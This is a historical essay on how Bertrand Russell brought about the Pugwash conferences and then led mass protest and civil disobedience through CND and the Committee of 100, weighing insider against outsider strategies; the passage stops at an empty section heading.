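# Bertrand Russell in Pugwash and the Nuclear Disarmament Movement

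## How Russell brought the Pugwash conferences about, 1945–1957

Bertrand Russell (1872–1970) was a British philosopher and logician who spent much of his old age campaigning against nuclear weapons. In 1955 he published a warning about the hydrogen bomb that Albert Einstein and nine others signed with him. The warning led to the Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs, private meetings where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed nuclear weapons and war. Russell became the first chairman of the committee that ran them. From 1958 he also led mass protest in Britain, first as president of the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament (CND) and then as head of the Committee of 100, which broke the law on purpose.

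Russell tried both insider and outsider strategies, for some years at the same time. An insider strategy seeks change through expertise, private access and the trust of decision-makers, as when a physicist explains fallout to a minister over dinner. An outsider strategy puts public pressure on the minister through campaigns, marches or civil disobedience (open, non-violent lawbreaking by people who accept the penalty). The two can conflict, since the minister may stop inviting the physicist after seeing him on a march.

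Russell's name carried weight for several reasons. He had helped found modern logic, won the Nobel Prize in Literature, and gone to prison for opposing the First World War. As the third Earl Russell, he also had an inherited seat in the House of Lords. He had disliked Soviet communism since visiting Russia in 1920 and had often said so in print. This mattered a great deal in the 1950s, when Western opponents of the bomb could expect critics to call them Soviet stooges.

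### From threatening war to warning against it

Russell spoke in the House of Lords only six times in about four decades, by Willis's count in *Russell in the Lords*, and questions of war and peace drew him there. On 28 November 1945, less than four months after Hiroshima, he told the House that "either war stops or else the whole of civilized mankind stops" (Lenz 1996, *Pugwash and Russell's Legacy*) and called for an international body to control atomic power. He also predicted the hydrogen bomb. The Polish-born physicist Joseph Rotblat, who had worked on the atomic bomb at Los Alamos, knew that Americans were already researching such a weapon, but Russell did not, as Rotblat (1998) recalled in *Bertrand Russell and the Pugwash Movement*.

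For the next few years Russell's remedy was to threaten the Soviet Union with war. Only the United States had the bomb until August 1949, and Russell wanted the Americans to lead an alliance that would grow into a world government. The alliance would press the Soviet Union to join. If the Soviet leaders still refused after time to think it over, Russell believed war against them would be justified, and he added that a "casus belli would not be difficult to find." Scholars still dispute whether this counts as advocating preventive war. Blitz, in *Did Russell Advocate Preventive Atomic War Against the USSR?*, argues that it does not, because Russell made the threat to avoid war and never called for an immediate attack. Perkins (1994) attributes to Russell only the conditional claim that the West ought to wage war on the Soviets unless they accept international control, not the unconditional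 claim that it ought to wage war on them.

Much of this seems to be a dispute about wording. A threat of this kind requires a willingness to carry it out, and Russell said he had been willing. In a 1959 BBC exchange that The Spectator (1996) reprinted, an interviewer asked him whether he had advocated preventive war against Soviet Russia, and he replied that it was "entirely true" and that he did not repent of it. People at the time also understood him this way. Bone reports that in November 1950, more than a year after the first Soviet test, the Cambridge University Labour Club voted 28 to 8 to condemn his recent remarks on preventive war.

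These views did not hurt Russell's standing with the British government, and he was closer to it then than he would ever be again. During the Berlin airlift the Foreign Office invited him to Berlin to strengthen morale, and he wrote for a series of anti-communist booklets that the ministry secretly subsidised, as Bone describes in *Bertrand Russell as Cold War Propagandist* (2005).

Russell later attributed his change of mind to Stalin's death in 1953 and the American hydrogen bomb test at Bikini Atoll on 1 March 1954. The change was slower than that suggests. Bone (2001), in *Russell and the Communist-Aligned Peace Movement in the Mid-1950s*, finds it uneven, and thinks Russell's growing hostility to the United States drove it more than any warmth towards Moscow. Late in 1955, months after the manifesto, Russell still wrote privately that nuclear weapons on both sides kept the peace. He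 did not yet favour unilateral disarmament, in which a state gives up its nuclear weapons without waiting for others to do the same.

The Bikini bomb had a yield of 15 megatons, about a thousand times that of the Hiroshima bomb, and its fallout fell on a Japanese fishing boat, the Lucky Dragon. One of the crew later died. Russell and Rotblat met six weeks afterwards, on 13 April 1954, at a BBC television programme about the new weapon. Rotblat explained the physics and repeated the official line that the bomb added little radioactivity. A few months later a Japanese scientist showed him measurements from the boat that contradicted this. Rotblat worked out that the bomb must have had a third stage, a layer of uranium that split under the neutrons from the fusion stage and multiplied the fallout. He kept Russell informed of his work.

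On 23 December 1954 Russell gave a BBC radio talk called "Man's Peril" to an audience of perhaps seven million. He suggested that neutral states set up a commission to report on what a nuclear war would do. McMaster University's *Remember your humanity, and forget the rest* credits the response to the talk with pushing him back into protest.

### The manifesto and its signatures

Two of the letters that followed the broadcast shaped what came next. On 21 January 1955 the German physicist Max Born, who had just won a Nobel Prize, proposed that an international group of laureates sign a statement in the spirit of the talk. Ten days later Frédéric Joliot-Curie wrote from France to propose a conference of scientists. Joliot-Curie, also a Nobel laureate, was a Communist and president of the World Federation of Scientific Workers, which was widely regarded as pro-Soviet. Russell preferred Born's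 idea. He wanted a short declaration by a few eminent people who had, as he told Joliot-Curie, "no common political complexion". Even so, the declaration was probably his second choice. Bone thinks Russell had higher hopes for the neutral commission until the Indian government backed away in late March.

Russell approached Einstein in February, and Einstein liked the plan and told him to take charge of it. On 18 April Russell was flying from Rome to Paris when the pilot announced that Einstein had died. Russell thought the project was finished. At his hotel in Paris he found a letter from Einstein, forwarded from London, agreeing to sign. McMaster University's *Einstein's Approval of the Manifesto* gives Einstein's wording as "gladly willing to sign your excellent statement".

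The story is true but incomplete. Russell had sent the draft to Einstein and seventeen other people in early April, and answers were coming in before he had Einstein's signature. The physiologist Lord Adrian wrote to decline on 12 April, as Nickerson (2013) shows in *Taking a Stand*, her study of Russell's correspondence with the scientists. Rotblat mistakenly remembered Russell starting to collect other signatures only after he had Einstein's. Lenz remarks that Russell loved to tell stories in which great events hang on marvellous accidents.

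Einstein's death also made the bargaining with Joliot-Curie much harder, because nobody could now alter the text without removing Einstein's signature. Russell had already conceded a paragraph welcoming an agreement to renounce nuclear weapons. This was Soviet policy, and Russell thought such an agreement close to useless, since both sides would build the bombs again once a war began. He told the American geneticist Hermann Muller that he had included the paragraph "to conciliate Communist opinion", and Muller signed only after Russell agreed to print Muller's reservations in a footnote. Joliot-Curie had also got the call for a conference into the opening lines, working through Eric Burhop, a left-wing physicist in London. He accepted in principle that the text was now fixed but kept asking for changes until the night before publication, when his deputy, Pierre Biquard, came over from Paris.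 Russell later told Rotblat that next to Biquard, Burhop was "the bluest of Tories". The text stayed as Einstein had signed it.

Eleven people eventually signed: Russell, Einstein, seven other physicists (Born, Joliot-Curie, Rotblat, Cecil Powell of Britain, Percy Bridgman of the United States, Leopold Infeld of Poland and Hideki Yukawa of Japan), Muller, and the American chemist Linus Pauling. The group was less balanced than Russell had wanted. Infeld was the only signatory from a communist country, and the Soviet, Chinese and Indian scientists Russell invited did not sign. Born agreed to sign, but his letter expressed such reservations about the communists on the list that Russell seems to have mistaken it for a refusal and left Born's name off the first version.

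Some scientists refused because of who else was involved. Otto Hahn, the German chemist, objected to the number of communists. The American chemist Harold Urey wrote that he could put up with communists from communist countries but not with those from democratic ones. Others wanted to remain credible as impartial judges. Adrian had an informal part in official inquiries into the risks of testing, and Homi Bhabha, the Indian physicist, was collecting data on the effects of nuclear weapons. Both were following an insider strategy, which they thought even a very mild public statement could threaten. Wolfgang Pauli, the Austrian physicist, thought that the moral force needed to move governments could come only from a broader base than scientists alone. Russell would reach much the same view a few years later.

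### What the manifesto argued, and to whom

Russell argued from self-interest. He said that hydrogen bombs could end the human species, and that the combatants in any future world war would use them, whatever they had promised in peacetime. Neither side could now get what it wanted from a world war, so governments should admit this publicly and settle their disputes by other means. Russell had little patience with people who thought the bomb more wicked than earlier weapons, because he thought warfare had always been as wicked as people knew how to make it. The difference now was that nobody could win. He concluded that the choice was between ending war and ending mankind, and the National WWII Museum's *Standing against "Universal Death"* points out that he allowed no middle option.

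The Swedish physicist Manne Siegbahn objected that every government already declared that it hated war, so one more resolution would have little effect, and that the Soviet side might use it as propaganda. He was right that governments could profess peace without risk, but Russell was asking them for a riskier statement, a public admission that war could not serve their own cause. The Soviet premier Georgy Malenkov had come close to it in March 1954, when he said that another world war would destroy world civilisation. His rivals replied that only capitalism would perish. The charge of defeatism weakened him, and he lost his post in February 1955.

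The manifesto opens by calling on scientists to "assemble in conference" and judge the danger, and Pugwash grew out of this call. It closes by asking the world's scientists and the general public to support a resolution, which the Nuclear Museum reproduces, urging governments to give up world war as an instrument of policy. The marches and sit-downs that Russell later led grew out of this appeal to the public, though the text does not mention such methods.

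Russell thought scientists had a special duty to speak because their work had created the danger, and that their training in detachment might let them agree where politicians could not. But he told Muller in July 1955 that a conference of scientists should state the facts and not discuss how to avoid war, because they had "no special competence" on that question. He thought they should go further only as citizens, but the Pugwash scientists were soon discussing much more than facts.

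### From Caxton Hall to Nova Scotia

Russell released the manifesto at a press conference in London on 9 July 1955. The organisers expected little interest and booked a small room, but later changed the booking to a larger one and then to the largest in the building, which reporters filled. Rotblat was on holiday in an Irish village, and he learned at the police station, which had the only telephone, that Russell wanted him to chair the event so that he could deal with technical questions about the bomb. Rotblat and Pugwash's *London Launch of the Russell-Einstein Manifesto* (1955) both place the event at Caxton Hall. Kraft and Sachse (2020), in *The Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs*, put it at the Guildhall, which is almost certainly a mistake, since the typed transcript in Russell's papers also has Caxton Hall in its title.

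The conference took two more years to arrange. Jawaharlal Nehru, the Indian prime minister, offered to host it in New Delhi, and invitations went out for December 1956. Russell called the meeting off after the Suez crisis and the Hungarian uprising broke out. The Greek shipowner Aristotle Onassis offered to pay if the scientists would meet in Monaco or on his yacht, but Russell did not want his money.

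That left Cyrus Eaton, a Canadian-born industrialist in Ohio, who had written to Russell within days of the launch and offered to pay for a meeting at Pugwash, his birthplace in Nova Scotia. Some of the group had thought the letter was a hoax, because British children knew Captain Pugwash as a cartoon pirate. Rotblat recalled going back to Eaton after the Indian plan collapsed, but the letters Nickerson cites show that he and Russell were already discussing Eaton's offer in early September 1956, before the Hungarian uprising. Eaton's only condition was that the meeting be held at Pugwash. Russell and Rotblat kept control of the proceedings and the publicity.

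The organisers found it harder to attract participants than to raise the money. They sent 64 invitations, and in late April 1957 Rotblat complained to Russell of a "very poor response". In the end 30 scientists accepted and 22 came. Seven were from the United States, three each from the Soviet Union and Japan, two each from Britain and Canada, and one each from China, Poland, France, Austria and Australia. Kraft and Sachse count four Soviets, perhaps because they include Vladimir Pavlichenko, who came as an interpreter. At the first session Pavlichenko added propaganda while translating a Soviet statement, until the Russian-born American biophysicist Eugene Rabinowitch gave a correct translation.

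Russell, who was 85 and not well enough to travel, sent a recorded message naming Powell and Rotblat as his deputies. From 7 July the scientists met behind closed doors in a Masonic hall that doubled as the village school. Rotblat had thought the talks more likely than not to break down, but the scientists agreed on a report about radiation hazards after finding that the Soviet and Western estimates differed more in approach than in substance. On arms control they only listed subjects for later discussion. They also endorsed a statement that science works best when free of any doctrine imposed from outside, a notable step for the Soviet and Chinese delegates. Before leaving they set up a Continuing Committee of five, with Russell as chairman, to arrange more meetings.

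### Who founded Pugwash

Rotblat and Rabinowitch have a good claim to having started the conferences. They had been planning an East–West meeting of scientists since soon after Stalin's death, on behalf of British and American scientists' associations, and by 1955 they had an agenda, which the 1957 conference used. Yet in *The Early Days of Pugwash*, Rotblat (2001) credited Russell with starting the movement. His word deserves weight because he was giving up some of the credit himself.

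The communists' part in the origins of Pugwash was disputed. In 1961 Burhop wrote a history that traced Pugwash almost entirely to the World Federation of Scientific Workers. Rotblat protested to Russell that the account was biased and would help their critics in the US Senate, where a committee had just attacked Pugwash as a Soviet tool. According to a summary in McMaster University's *BRACERS Notes*, Russell replied that he had welcomed help from individual members of the federation but not from the federation itself. But he also said that Joliot-Curie's insistence had helped persuade him to support the idea of conferences.

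Joliot-Curie and Burhop probably deserve more credit than they received in early accounts of Pugwash. In November 1955 Burhop sent Russell the names of four Soviet academicians who would probably help to call the conference. Two of them, Dmitri Skobeltzyn and Alexander Topchiev, were among the three Soviets who came to Nova Scotia. Burhop also came, but Russell feared that Burhop's politics would discredit the meeting and kept him off the list of participants. He appears in the record as scientific staff.

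Eaton paid for the meeting, and without him it would have happened later or not at all, but he credited Russell with the leading role. Born, who first suggested Russell's statement, then organised a separate appeal with Hahn. Eighteen Nobel laureates issued it six days after Russell's. On Infeld's advice, Born and Hahn had limited it to scientists with Western sympathies.

Russell contributed an invitation that both sides could accept, though neither the idea of a conference nor its agenda was really his. Most Western scientists would have stayed away if Joliot-Curie had invited them, and Rotblat was still little known. Russell could tell Joliot-Curie directly that he was an anti-communist and wanted to work with him for exactly that reason. He could also approach Americans as someone who had been ready to threaten Moscow with war a few years earlier.

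## Why Russell turned to mass protest and civil disobedience, 1958–1963

Pugwash gave the general public nothing to do, although the manifesto had appealed to the public as well. Within months, other people gave the public a way to take part. Britain had tested its first hydrogen bombs in the Pacific in 1957, and on 2 November that year the writer J. B. Priestley argued in the New Statesman, a left-wing weekly, that Britain should disarm unilaterally. The editor, Kingsley Martin, had sent Russell the proofs, and Russell (1957) replied a week later with a sympathetic letter. So many readers wrote in support that Martin held a meeting on 10 December to discuss a national campaign.

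Less famous people had done the early organizing. In *Tremble, Dammit!*, a sardonic history of the movement, Greer (1963) singles out Gertrude Fishwick, a retired civil servant who cycled around north London collecting support against bomb tests. Her local committee grew into a national council with Russell among its sponsors, and in January 1958 the sponsors met at the house of John Collins, an Anglican canon. They formed CND, with Collins as chairman and Russell as president, and launched it to overflow crowds at Central Hall, Westminster, on 17 February, two days after Fishwick died.

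CND took up Priestley's aim and pursued it through lawful persuasion. It printed pamphlets, held meetings and, above all, tried to win over the Labour Party, where many of its best-known supporters already had a voice. It hoped Labour would adopt the policy, win a general election and carry it out in government. But the Conservatives won the 1959 election by a landslide. Labour's conference at Scarborough voted narrowly for unilateralism in October 1960, though Greer thinks this was mainly because the party was in disarray after its defeat. The Labour leader, Hugh Gaitskell, opposed the new policy and persuaded the next conference, at Blackpool in 1961, to reverse it by a large majority.

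### The Direct Action Committee and Schoenman's proposal

The Direct Action Committee, a smaller and largely pacifist group formed in 1957, relied less on political parties. At Easter 1958 it organised the first march from London to the atomic weapons plant at Aldermaston, at first expecting 50 or 60 people. Several thousand set out from Trafalgar Square, and 600 or 700 walked the whole fifty-odd miles. CND kept its distance until the day the march began and later took over the event.

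The group's illegal actions drew far fewer people. In December 1958 its members twice tried to obstruct work on a rocket base at North Pickenham in Norfolk, and thirty went to prison for two weeks. The group also urged building workers to stop work at such sites, and by its own account two of them left their jobs.

Russell supported both CND and the Direct Action Committee and thought they should stay independent of each other. By the summer of 1960 he had grown impatient with CND, but he also found the direct actionists' protests "too often concerned with individual testimony". Ralph Schoenman, a young American activist, came to see him in Wales at the end of July, according to Russell's *Private Memorandum Concerning Ralph Schoenman*. Schoenman wanted to combine CND's numbers with the Direct Action Committee's lawbreaking. The courts could easily jail thirty people, but thousands might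 fill the prisons and force the government to respond. The idea was not his alone, as he had been discussing it since early that year with members of the Direct Action Committee and with left-wing intellectuals, including Stuart Hall and Ralph Miliband.

Schoenman became Russell's secretary, and many people in the movement distrusted him. Some feared that outsiders had planted him to disrupt it. CND's online history leaves the question open but gives no evidence that he was planted. Russell wrote in April 1961 that he had "never known Schoenman either to lie or to evade responsibility", but he broke off relations with Schoenman in July 1969.

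### The break with Collins

Russell found that he could not work with Collins, who opposed unlawful protest. He meant to announce the new group after the Scarborough conference, preferably after a unilateralist victory there, and then use civil disobedience to take the issue to the wider public. In about the second week of September he sent a form letter, listed in the Russell Archives' *BRACERS Record Detail for 59441* (2014), inviting people to join "The Committee of 100 for Civil Disobedience Against Nuclear Warfare". One copy went by mistake to John Connell, a Conservative military historian, who gave it to the press. The news came out before the conference, while Russell was still president of CND.

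Accounts differ on how much Collins, CND's chairman, knew about the plan. According to CND's history, Russell had not told him, and Collins was very annoyed to hear of the Committee from the publisher Victor Gollancz, whom Russell had invited to join. Russell recalled in *The Autobiography of Bertrand Russell* that he had discussed the plan with Collins, who neither supported nor opposed it and asked only that he announce nothing until the conference was over. Russell agreed, and then saw no reason to consult him about the daily preparations. Both accounts may be largely true, since Collins could have known of the idea without knowing that Russell, CND's president, was already recruiting for it. But even by his own account, Russell treated Collins high-handedly.

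The leak did less harm than it might have, because the unilateralists won at Scarborough anyway. Russell and Collins signed a joint statement on 6 October, but their quarrel continued. On 21 October Russell sent his resignation to Collins and to every member of CND's executive, and the Committee of 100 held its launch meeting in London the next day. McMaster University's *Fused, Fizzing, and Ready to Go Off* dates the resignation to 24 October, probably because that is the date on his press statement.

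The organisers wanted a hundred public names to widen the movement's appeal, and they recruited heavily in the arts. The playwrights John Osborne, Shelagh Delaney and Arnold Wesker joined, as did the painter Augustus John and the jazz singer George Melly. A long list was also practical, because the organisers planned from the start for only some members to risk prison at any one time, leaving others free to lead. Few of the hundred did much of the Committee's work, and Nicolas Walter, a prominent member, later said they were in effect a front for an anarchist organisation.

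### Russell's case for breaking the law

The day before the first sit-down, the New Statesman published *Civil disobedience* (Russell, 1961) with an editors' note rejecting both his assumptions and his tactics. Russell defended breaking a law to change policy, and he frankly called this a means of propaganda. He set aside conscientious objection, in which a person refuses to obey a law that commands something wicked.

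Russell's main premise was that nuclear war could start by accident. Military observers had already mistaken the moon and flights of geese for Russian missiles. The American defence expert Oskar Morgenstern thought nuclear war more likely than not, and the novelist and scientist Sir Charles Snow said some of the bombs were certain to go off within ten years. Russell, who was still chairman of Pugwash's Continuing Committee, also recommended the papers of the Pugwash conferences, using its scientists' work to support a call to break the law.

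Snow's ten years passed without a nuclear explosion in war or by accident, so he was wrong to call one certain. But the risk was clearly real, as the Cuban missile crisis showed only twenty months after Russell's article.

Russell added that Britain had no control over the danger. American bomber crews on British bases took their orders directly from Washington. The Americans were also about to base submarines carrying Polaris missiles at Holy Loch in Scotland, and when the prime minister, Harold Macmillan, said that the US would consult Britain before firing the missiles, the US government contradicted him. Russell was right on this point. According to CND's history, the Cabinet had hoped in July 1960 for a "joint decision in an emergency", but the Americans would not agree to one.

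Most people knew none of this, Russell thought, because politicians, their advisers, newspapers and broadcasters misled them. CND had done valuable work in spreading the facts, but the press had grown used to its marches and was beginning to doubt their news value, so the movement also needed "such actions as the press is sure to report". Perhaps even more important, he thought, was that many people believed individuals could do nothing against governments, which he called "a complete mistake". He argued that if everyone who disapproved of the policy joined in mass civil disobedience, they could make it impossible to carry out.

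Russell moved quickly here between two rather different aims, gaining publicity and making a policy impossible. A few thousand people sitting in the road can get a story into the newspapers and leave the voters to judge it. Making a policy impossible takes far more people, and it bypasses the voters. The difference matters for the objection that nobody may break the law in a democracy, where citizens can change it by voting.

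Russell had two replies to that objection. He pointed out that after 1945 the victorious governments had punished Germans for obeying laws that commanded atrocities. He saw no logical proof that a democratic government could not command atrocities too, or that its citizens would have to obey if it did. He also argued that voters are busy and form their opinions from whatever information is easy to find, which the authorities can distort.

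The German example fits conscientious objection better than a sit-down, since a law against blocking a street doesn't order anyone to commit an atrocity. The point about information is stronger and partly justifies breaking the law for publicity. It offers much less justification for breaking the law to compel others, because any minority can believe that the press has misled everyone else. Labour's vote at Scarborough four months earlier also suggested that lawful methods could still work.

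A more practical objection was that lawbreaking would put people off. Russell answered that the movement had found it extremely difficult to get any attention before it turned to direct action. He said he had no views in principle for or against civil disobedience, and in December 1960 he told a correspondent that the right amount of it depended on "the effect on public opinion", as the Russell Archives record. By this standard, he would have to count the sit-downs a failure if they put the public off.

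### The sit-downs of 1961

The Committee would not hold a sit-down unless at least 2,000 people had pledged to take part. It asked them to stay quiet and orderly, to go limp if the police arrested them, and to refuse all cooperation until they were inside the police station.

On 18 February 1961 the demonstrators marched from Marble Arch to Trafalgar Square and on to the Ministry of Defence. They timed the protest for the expected arrival on the Clyde of the Proteus, the American depot ship for the Polaris submarines. Russell, who was 88, taped a message of protest to the ministry's doors and sat in the street for nearly three hours. Estimates of the number who sat down run from 1,000 to 6,000, and the People's History Museum's *Committee of 100* (1961) gives 4,000. The police arrested nobody, which surprised the Committee. Russell had warned a friend that he might not be at large afterwards.

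CND's annual conference in March kept to lawful methods but congratulated the Committee and the Direct Action Committee. It described the different forms of protest as "three techniques in a united attack on preparations for nuclear war", according to CND's history. At the next sit-down, in Parliament Square on 29 April, the police arrested 826 people.

The Committee planned its largest demonstration for 17 September, in Trafalgar Square and at Holy Loch. A week beforehand, a London court summoned Russell, his wife Edith and other members for inciting the public to break the peace. The court acted under the *Justices of the Peace Act 1361*, which lets magistrates demand sureties for good behaviour. CND's history calls it the "Defence of the Realm Act of 1361", perhaps through confusion with the First World War act of that name. An MP explained in a debate recorded in Hansard that a court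 can use this power to bind people over without charging them, and can jail them for up to six months if they refuse to be bound over.

Connexions' *Committee of 100 (United Kingdom)* gives the number of members summoned to court as 36, while Cobelens's *The Committee of 100* gives it as all hundred. Both report that 32 refused to promise good behaviour and went to prison. The magistrate sentenced the Russells to two months each, then reduced this to a week on medical grounds. Russell, now 89, served his week in Brixton Prison, where he had also been imprisoned during the First World War.

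His imprisonment gave the Committee a great deal of publicity. The police banned the demonstration under the Public Order Act, but between 12,000 and 15,000 people came into central London. Several thousand sat down, and the police made 1,314 arrests. CND's history suggests that the ban and the treatment of the Russells led some people to come in defence of civil liberties rather than to protest against nuclear weapons, so the turnout probably overstates support for the Committee's aims. The police handled some demonstrators roughly, and the force later reprimanded a sergeant who had let his men turn a fire hose on them.

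Russell recalled in his autobiography that pictures of the protest went around the world, but that the arrests upset the plan to keep some leaders free. The organisers had expected the police to arrest people for what they did on a particular day. Instead, the government had many of them arrested at once, for incitement, before the demonstration began.

### Wethersfield and the decline

After September the Committee moved from symbolic sit-downs to obstructing the weapons themselves. It announced protests at seven places for 9 December, including the air base at Wethersfield in Essex, where it planned for protesters to walk on to the runway and stop planes from taking off. Detectives raided its office beforehand and arrested six organisers. The coach company that was to take people to Wethersfield pulled out at the last moment, and the Committee had arranged no other transport. The government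 put 3,000 soldiers and police around the base. Between 5,000 and 7,000 people protested across the country, and the police arrested about 850. This would have looked impressive a year earlier, but in *Trafalgar Square*, the chapter of his autobiography on these years, Russell judged that the Committee had promised more than it could reasonably hope to deliver.

In February 1962 a jury at the Old Bailey convicted the six organisers of conspiracy under the Official Secrets Act. The five men received eighteen months each and Helen Allegranza twelve. The judge did not let them present their whole case. Russell insisted that he was equally responsible, but the authorities did not prosecute him, probably because jailing someone so famous the previous September had helped the Committee. Jailing six little-known people took away its staff and caused little public reaction, and the Committee could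 not fill the prisons if the government chose whom to jail.

The Committee's members also disagreed about its aims. Russell wanted publicity, the pacifists from the Direct Action Committee wanted to build a non-violent society, and Schoenman and the anarchists hoped for something closer to an insurrection. An internal memorandum at the end of 1961 said the Committee had become "a public spectacle", cut off from general opinion. The critic Herbert Read resigned, calling the Wethersfield action "strategically foolish", and by the end of 1962 about half of the original hundred had left. Against Russell's wishes, the Committee split into thirteen regional committees, though Greer thought only five were really active. In March 1962 the police arrested all 1,172 people at a sit-down in Parliament Square, but Russell had to call off a sit-down planned for 7,000 people in September because too few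 would come.

The movement might have been expected to rally during the Cuban missile crisis that October, but only twelve people turned up for one march on an air base. Russell acted on his own, by telegram. On 23 October he told President Kennedy that there was "no conceivable justification" for the American blockade of Cuba, and he appealed to the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, not to let it provoke him. The next day Khrushchev replied publicly to Russell, promising no reckless decisions and suggesting a summit. Kennedy told Russell to direct his attention "to the burglars rather than to those who have caught the burglars". Seckel (1984), in *Russell and the Cuban missile crisis*, argues that Russell gave Khrushchev a way to retreat without losing face, and cites the American diplomat Averell Harriman, who read the reply as a plea for help. The biographer Ronald Clark found no evidence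 that Russell affected events, and Ray Monk, whom Martin quotes in *Bertrand Russell's Role in the Cuban Missile Crisis*, thinks Khrushchev would have found another way to send the signal. This seems right, since the two leaders were also writing to each other directly. Russell told a friend that he had not altered history "by one hair's-breadth", according to McMaster University's *your attention might well be directed to the burglars*.

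In January 1963, at the age of 90, Russell resigned from the Committee, and he later wrote of being "so tried by the folly of some of the leading members". He still supported illegal action, and that spring he gave £50 to Spies for Peace, a secret group that included Committee members, to print documents about the bunkers from which officials would govern after a nuclear war. The group handed them out on the Aldermaston march, which dismayed CND's leaders.

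### Whether the Committee helped or harmed CND

A movement's more extreme groups can help or harm its moderate ones, which social scientists call the radical flank effect. In 1961 the Committee probably helped CND. It kept nuclear weapons in the news and raised more money in its first year than CND had in its own. It also reached people who might not have stayed with CND. Carroll (2011) interviewed 24 Committee members for *'Fill the jails'* and found that many came from left-wing or anarchist backgrounds and wanted to challenge the authorities, not merely petition them.

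Research cited by Connexions nevertheless found that public support for unilateralism fell during the months when the Committee was most active. On Russell's own test this counts heavily against the sit-downs, but other events could explain it. East Germany began building the Berlin Wall in August 1961, the Soviet Union resumed nuclear tests soon afterwards, and Gaitskell was campaigning hard against the unilateralists. The Blackpool defeat came only weeks after the large September sit-down, but Greer attributes it to Gaitskell and to fear of the left-wing union leader Frank Cousins. Greer had little sympathy for the Committee and was unlikely to spare it blame.

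The damage inside the movement is easier to trace. CND lost Russell as its president in a public quarrel, and it and the Committee of 100 drifted further apart each year. Because CND had no formal membership, it could not expel anyone and had no good way to separate itself from people who broke the law in the same cause. When Collins resigned as chairman in 1964, he said that "not all publicity is publicity for good", and that the Committee's quarrels had cost the movement its unity. Collins was not neutral, but by the end of 1961 some of the Committee's own members were making much the same complaint about publicity. The Committee dissolved in October 1968, while CND continued.

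## What Russell's two roles did to Pugwash, and what each method achieved

Russell organised the sit-downs while he was still chairman of Pugwash's Continuing Committee, and Pugwash depended on avoiding the publicity that the sit-downs sought. Russell had wanted Pugwash to hold large public conferences that would address resolutions to the whole world. At its first meeting, in December 1957, the committee had to choose between these, smaller conferences where scientists could think through the social effects of their work, and still smaller ones on immediate political problems, aimed at governments. The physicist Leo Szilard, who attended as a guest, argued fiercely for the small political ones. Rotblat recalled in 1998 that Szilard's choice won narrowly, in the only vote the committee ever took. In 2001 he said that the committee agreed, after two days of heated debate, to hold both kinds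 of smaller meeting. Russell lost on either account, though according to Rotblat, he later thought the decision wise.

Most Western scientists who gave an opinion also preferred small meetings. *Patronage Impossible* (Sachse 2020) describes a survey in which Soviet scientists overwhelmingly wanted large meetings that would sway the public. The Soviet government saw Pugwash as one peace movement among many and wanted it to be heard.

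The committee did address the public once in its early years. In September 1958, after a conference at Kitzbühel in Austria, nearly 10,000 people came to Vienna's city hall to hear ten speakers, including Russell. The scientists issued the Vienna Declaration there, a six-page statement of what Pugwash stood for. It called for an end to war and the arms race, warned of the hazards of bomb tests, and argued that scientists could help build trust between nations because they "easily find a common basis of understanding" across political differences. Only Szilard abstained, as he usually did from public statements. Newspapers in the Soviet Union and China reported the event in great detail, but it made little impression in the West.

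### How the private meetings worked

Pugwash had no members. Its committee decided whom to invite, often on a personal recommendation, and an invitation one year did not guarantee another. Participants represented only themselves. Nobody was supposed to reveal afterwards who had said what, so people could try out half-formed ideas or depart a little from their government's position. The organisers set aside small rooms for unplanned conversations. They sent the papers to participants and heads of government but not to the press, and called this "private but not secret". Kraft and Sachse see the conferences as an early forum for Track II diplomacy, in which influential private citizens from rival states talk unofficially and inform their governments.

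Communist governments chose which scientists to send to Pugwash for their political reliability, briefed them before each conference and questioned them afterwards, so what these scientists heard was likely to reach officials. Western scientists could criticise their governments freely, but many had trouble getting them to listen.

The American strategist Donald Brennan described one such exchange in *Personal Notes on the "Pugwash" Conferences on Science & World Affairs* (1963), which he wrote for a small circle of readers. At Cambridge in August 1962, a Soviet general, N. A. Talensky, told him that a commander whose division was about to be destroyed might use his nuclear weapons without permission. Brennan suggested fitting the weapons with combination locks and keeping the combinations at a higher headquarters. Talensky and two other Soviet participants were unimpressed, but the physicist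 Lev Artsimovitch studied a sketch of the idea for about half a minute and pointed out that the headquarters would become an attractive target. After they discussed it, he put the sketch in his pocket. Brennan was sure that the idea was new to Artsimovitch and that Artsimovitch would take it home, but could only guess whether he still had any connection with the Soviet weapons programme.

People with government connections would come to such meetings only if attending did not make them look disloyal. Rabinowitch, the American member of the original committee, wrote to Rotblat in May 1959 that scientists who wanted to rouse world opinion could ignore doubts about their respectability, but that for indirect communication between governments "the trust of the 'establishments' is indispensable".

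Rotblat guarded Pugwash's neutrality. In 1960 the Soviet government planned a world congress on disarmament in Moscow, and Topchiev, who led the Soviet group, formally asked Pugwash to send delegates. Several committee members were willing, but Rotblat persuaded them to refuse because the congress was plainly propaganda. Topchiev later thanked him privately. Rotblat also resisted his own government, and a British Foreign Office official complained that he ignored its advice about whom to invite.

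### What Russell did as chairman

Russell and Rotblat had tried to keep the protest movement and Pugwash apart. Rotblat was on CND's first executive committee, but early in 1958 the two men agreed that the aims of CND and Pugwash might sometimes conflict and that it would be wasteful for both men to be active in both groups. Rotblat left the executive after about a month to concentrate on Pugwash. Russell became increasingly involved in protest but kept the Pugwash chair.

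Rotblat, as secretary-general, did most of the work. BRACERS, the Russell Archives' catalogue of summaries of Russell's correspondence, lists many letters in which Rotblat encloses invitations for him to sign. Russell signed and posted them, and returned blank ones for Soviet scientists whom their academy had not yet named. He also asked a wealthy peer, Lord Simon, to pay for a public relations officer. In May 1960 he gave £100 towards a secretary for Rotblat, and that summer he promised up to £500 a year. He sent another £500 late in 1961, soon after his week in prison.

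He also chaired the committee when he could. McMaster University's summary of the minutes shows that he was in the chair from 5 to 7 March 1961, about two weeks after he sat down outside the Ministry of Defence. But he missed an emergency meeting on 10 September 1960, around the time he was sending out invitations to join the Committee of 100. At that meeting, the Americans explained that their colleagues were afraid to attend a conference in Moscow during a presidential election.

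In 1962 Russell sided with Rotblat in a serious quarrel with Wayland Young, the public relations officer, who refused to promote Rotblat's history of Pugwash unless Rotblat changed it. By Russell's account, Young accepted that the book was accurate but wanted to leave out facts that might alarm "timorous persons in the West". Russell advised Rotblat to suspend Young. That June he also wrote to the other committee members to postpone a planned Pugwash journal, after Powell and Rabinowitch had asked for more discussion. These letters in BRACERS suggest that Russell was still more than a figurehead. They also show how far his two roles had merged, because Schoenman, the young activist who had proposed the Committee of 100, was handling some of the correspondence. Rotblat distrusted Schoenman and tried unsuccessfully to raise money for a replacement.

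### Wolfson, Dodd and Eaton

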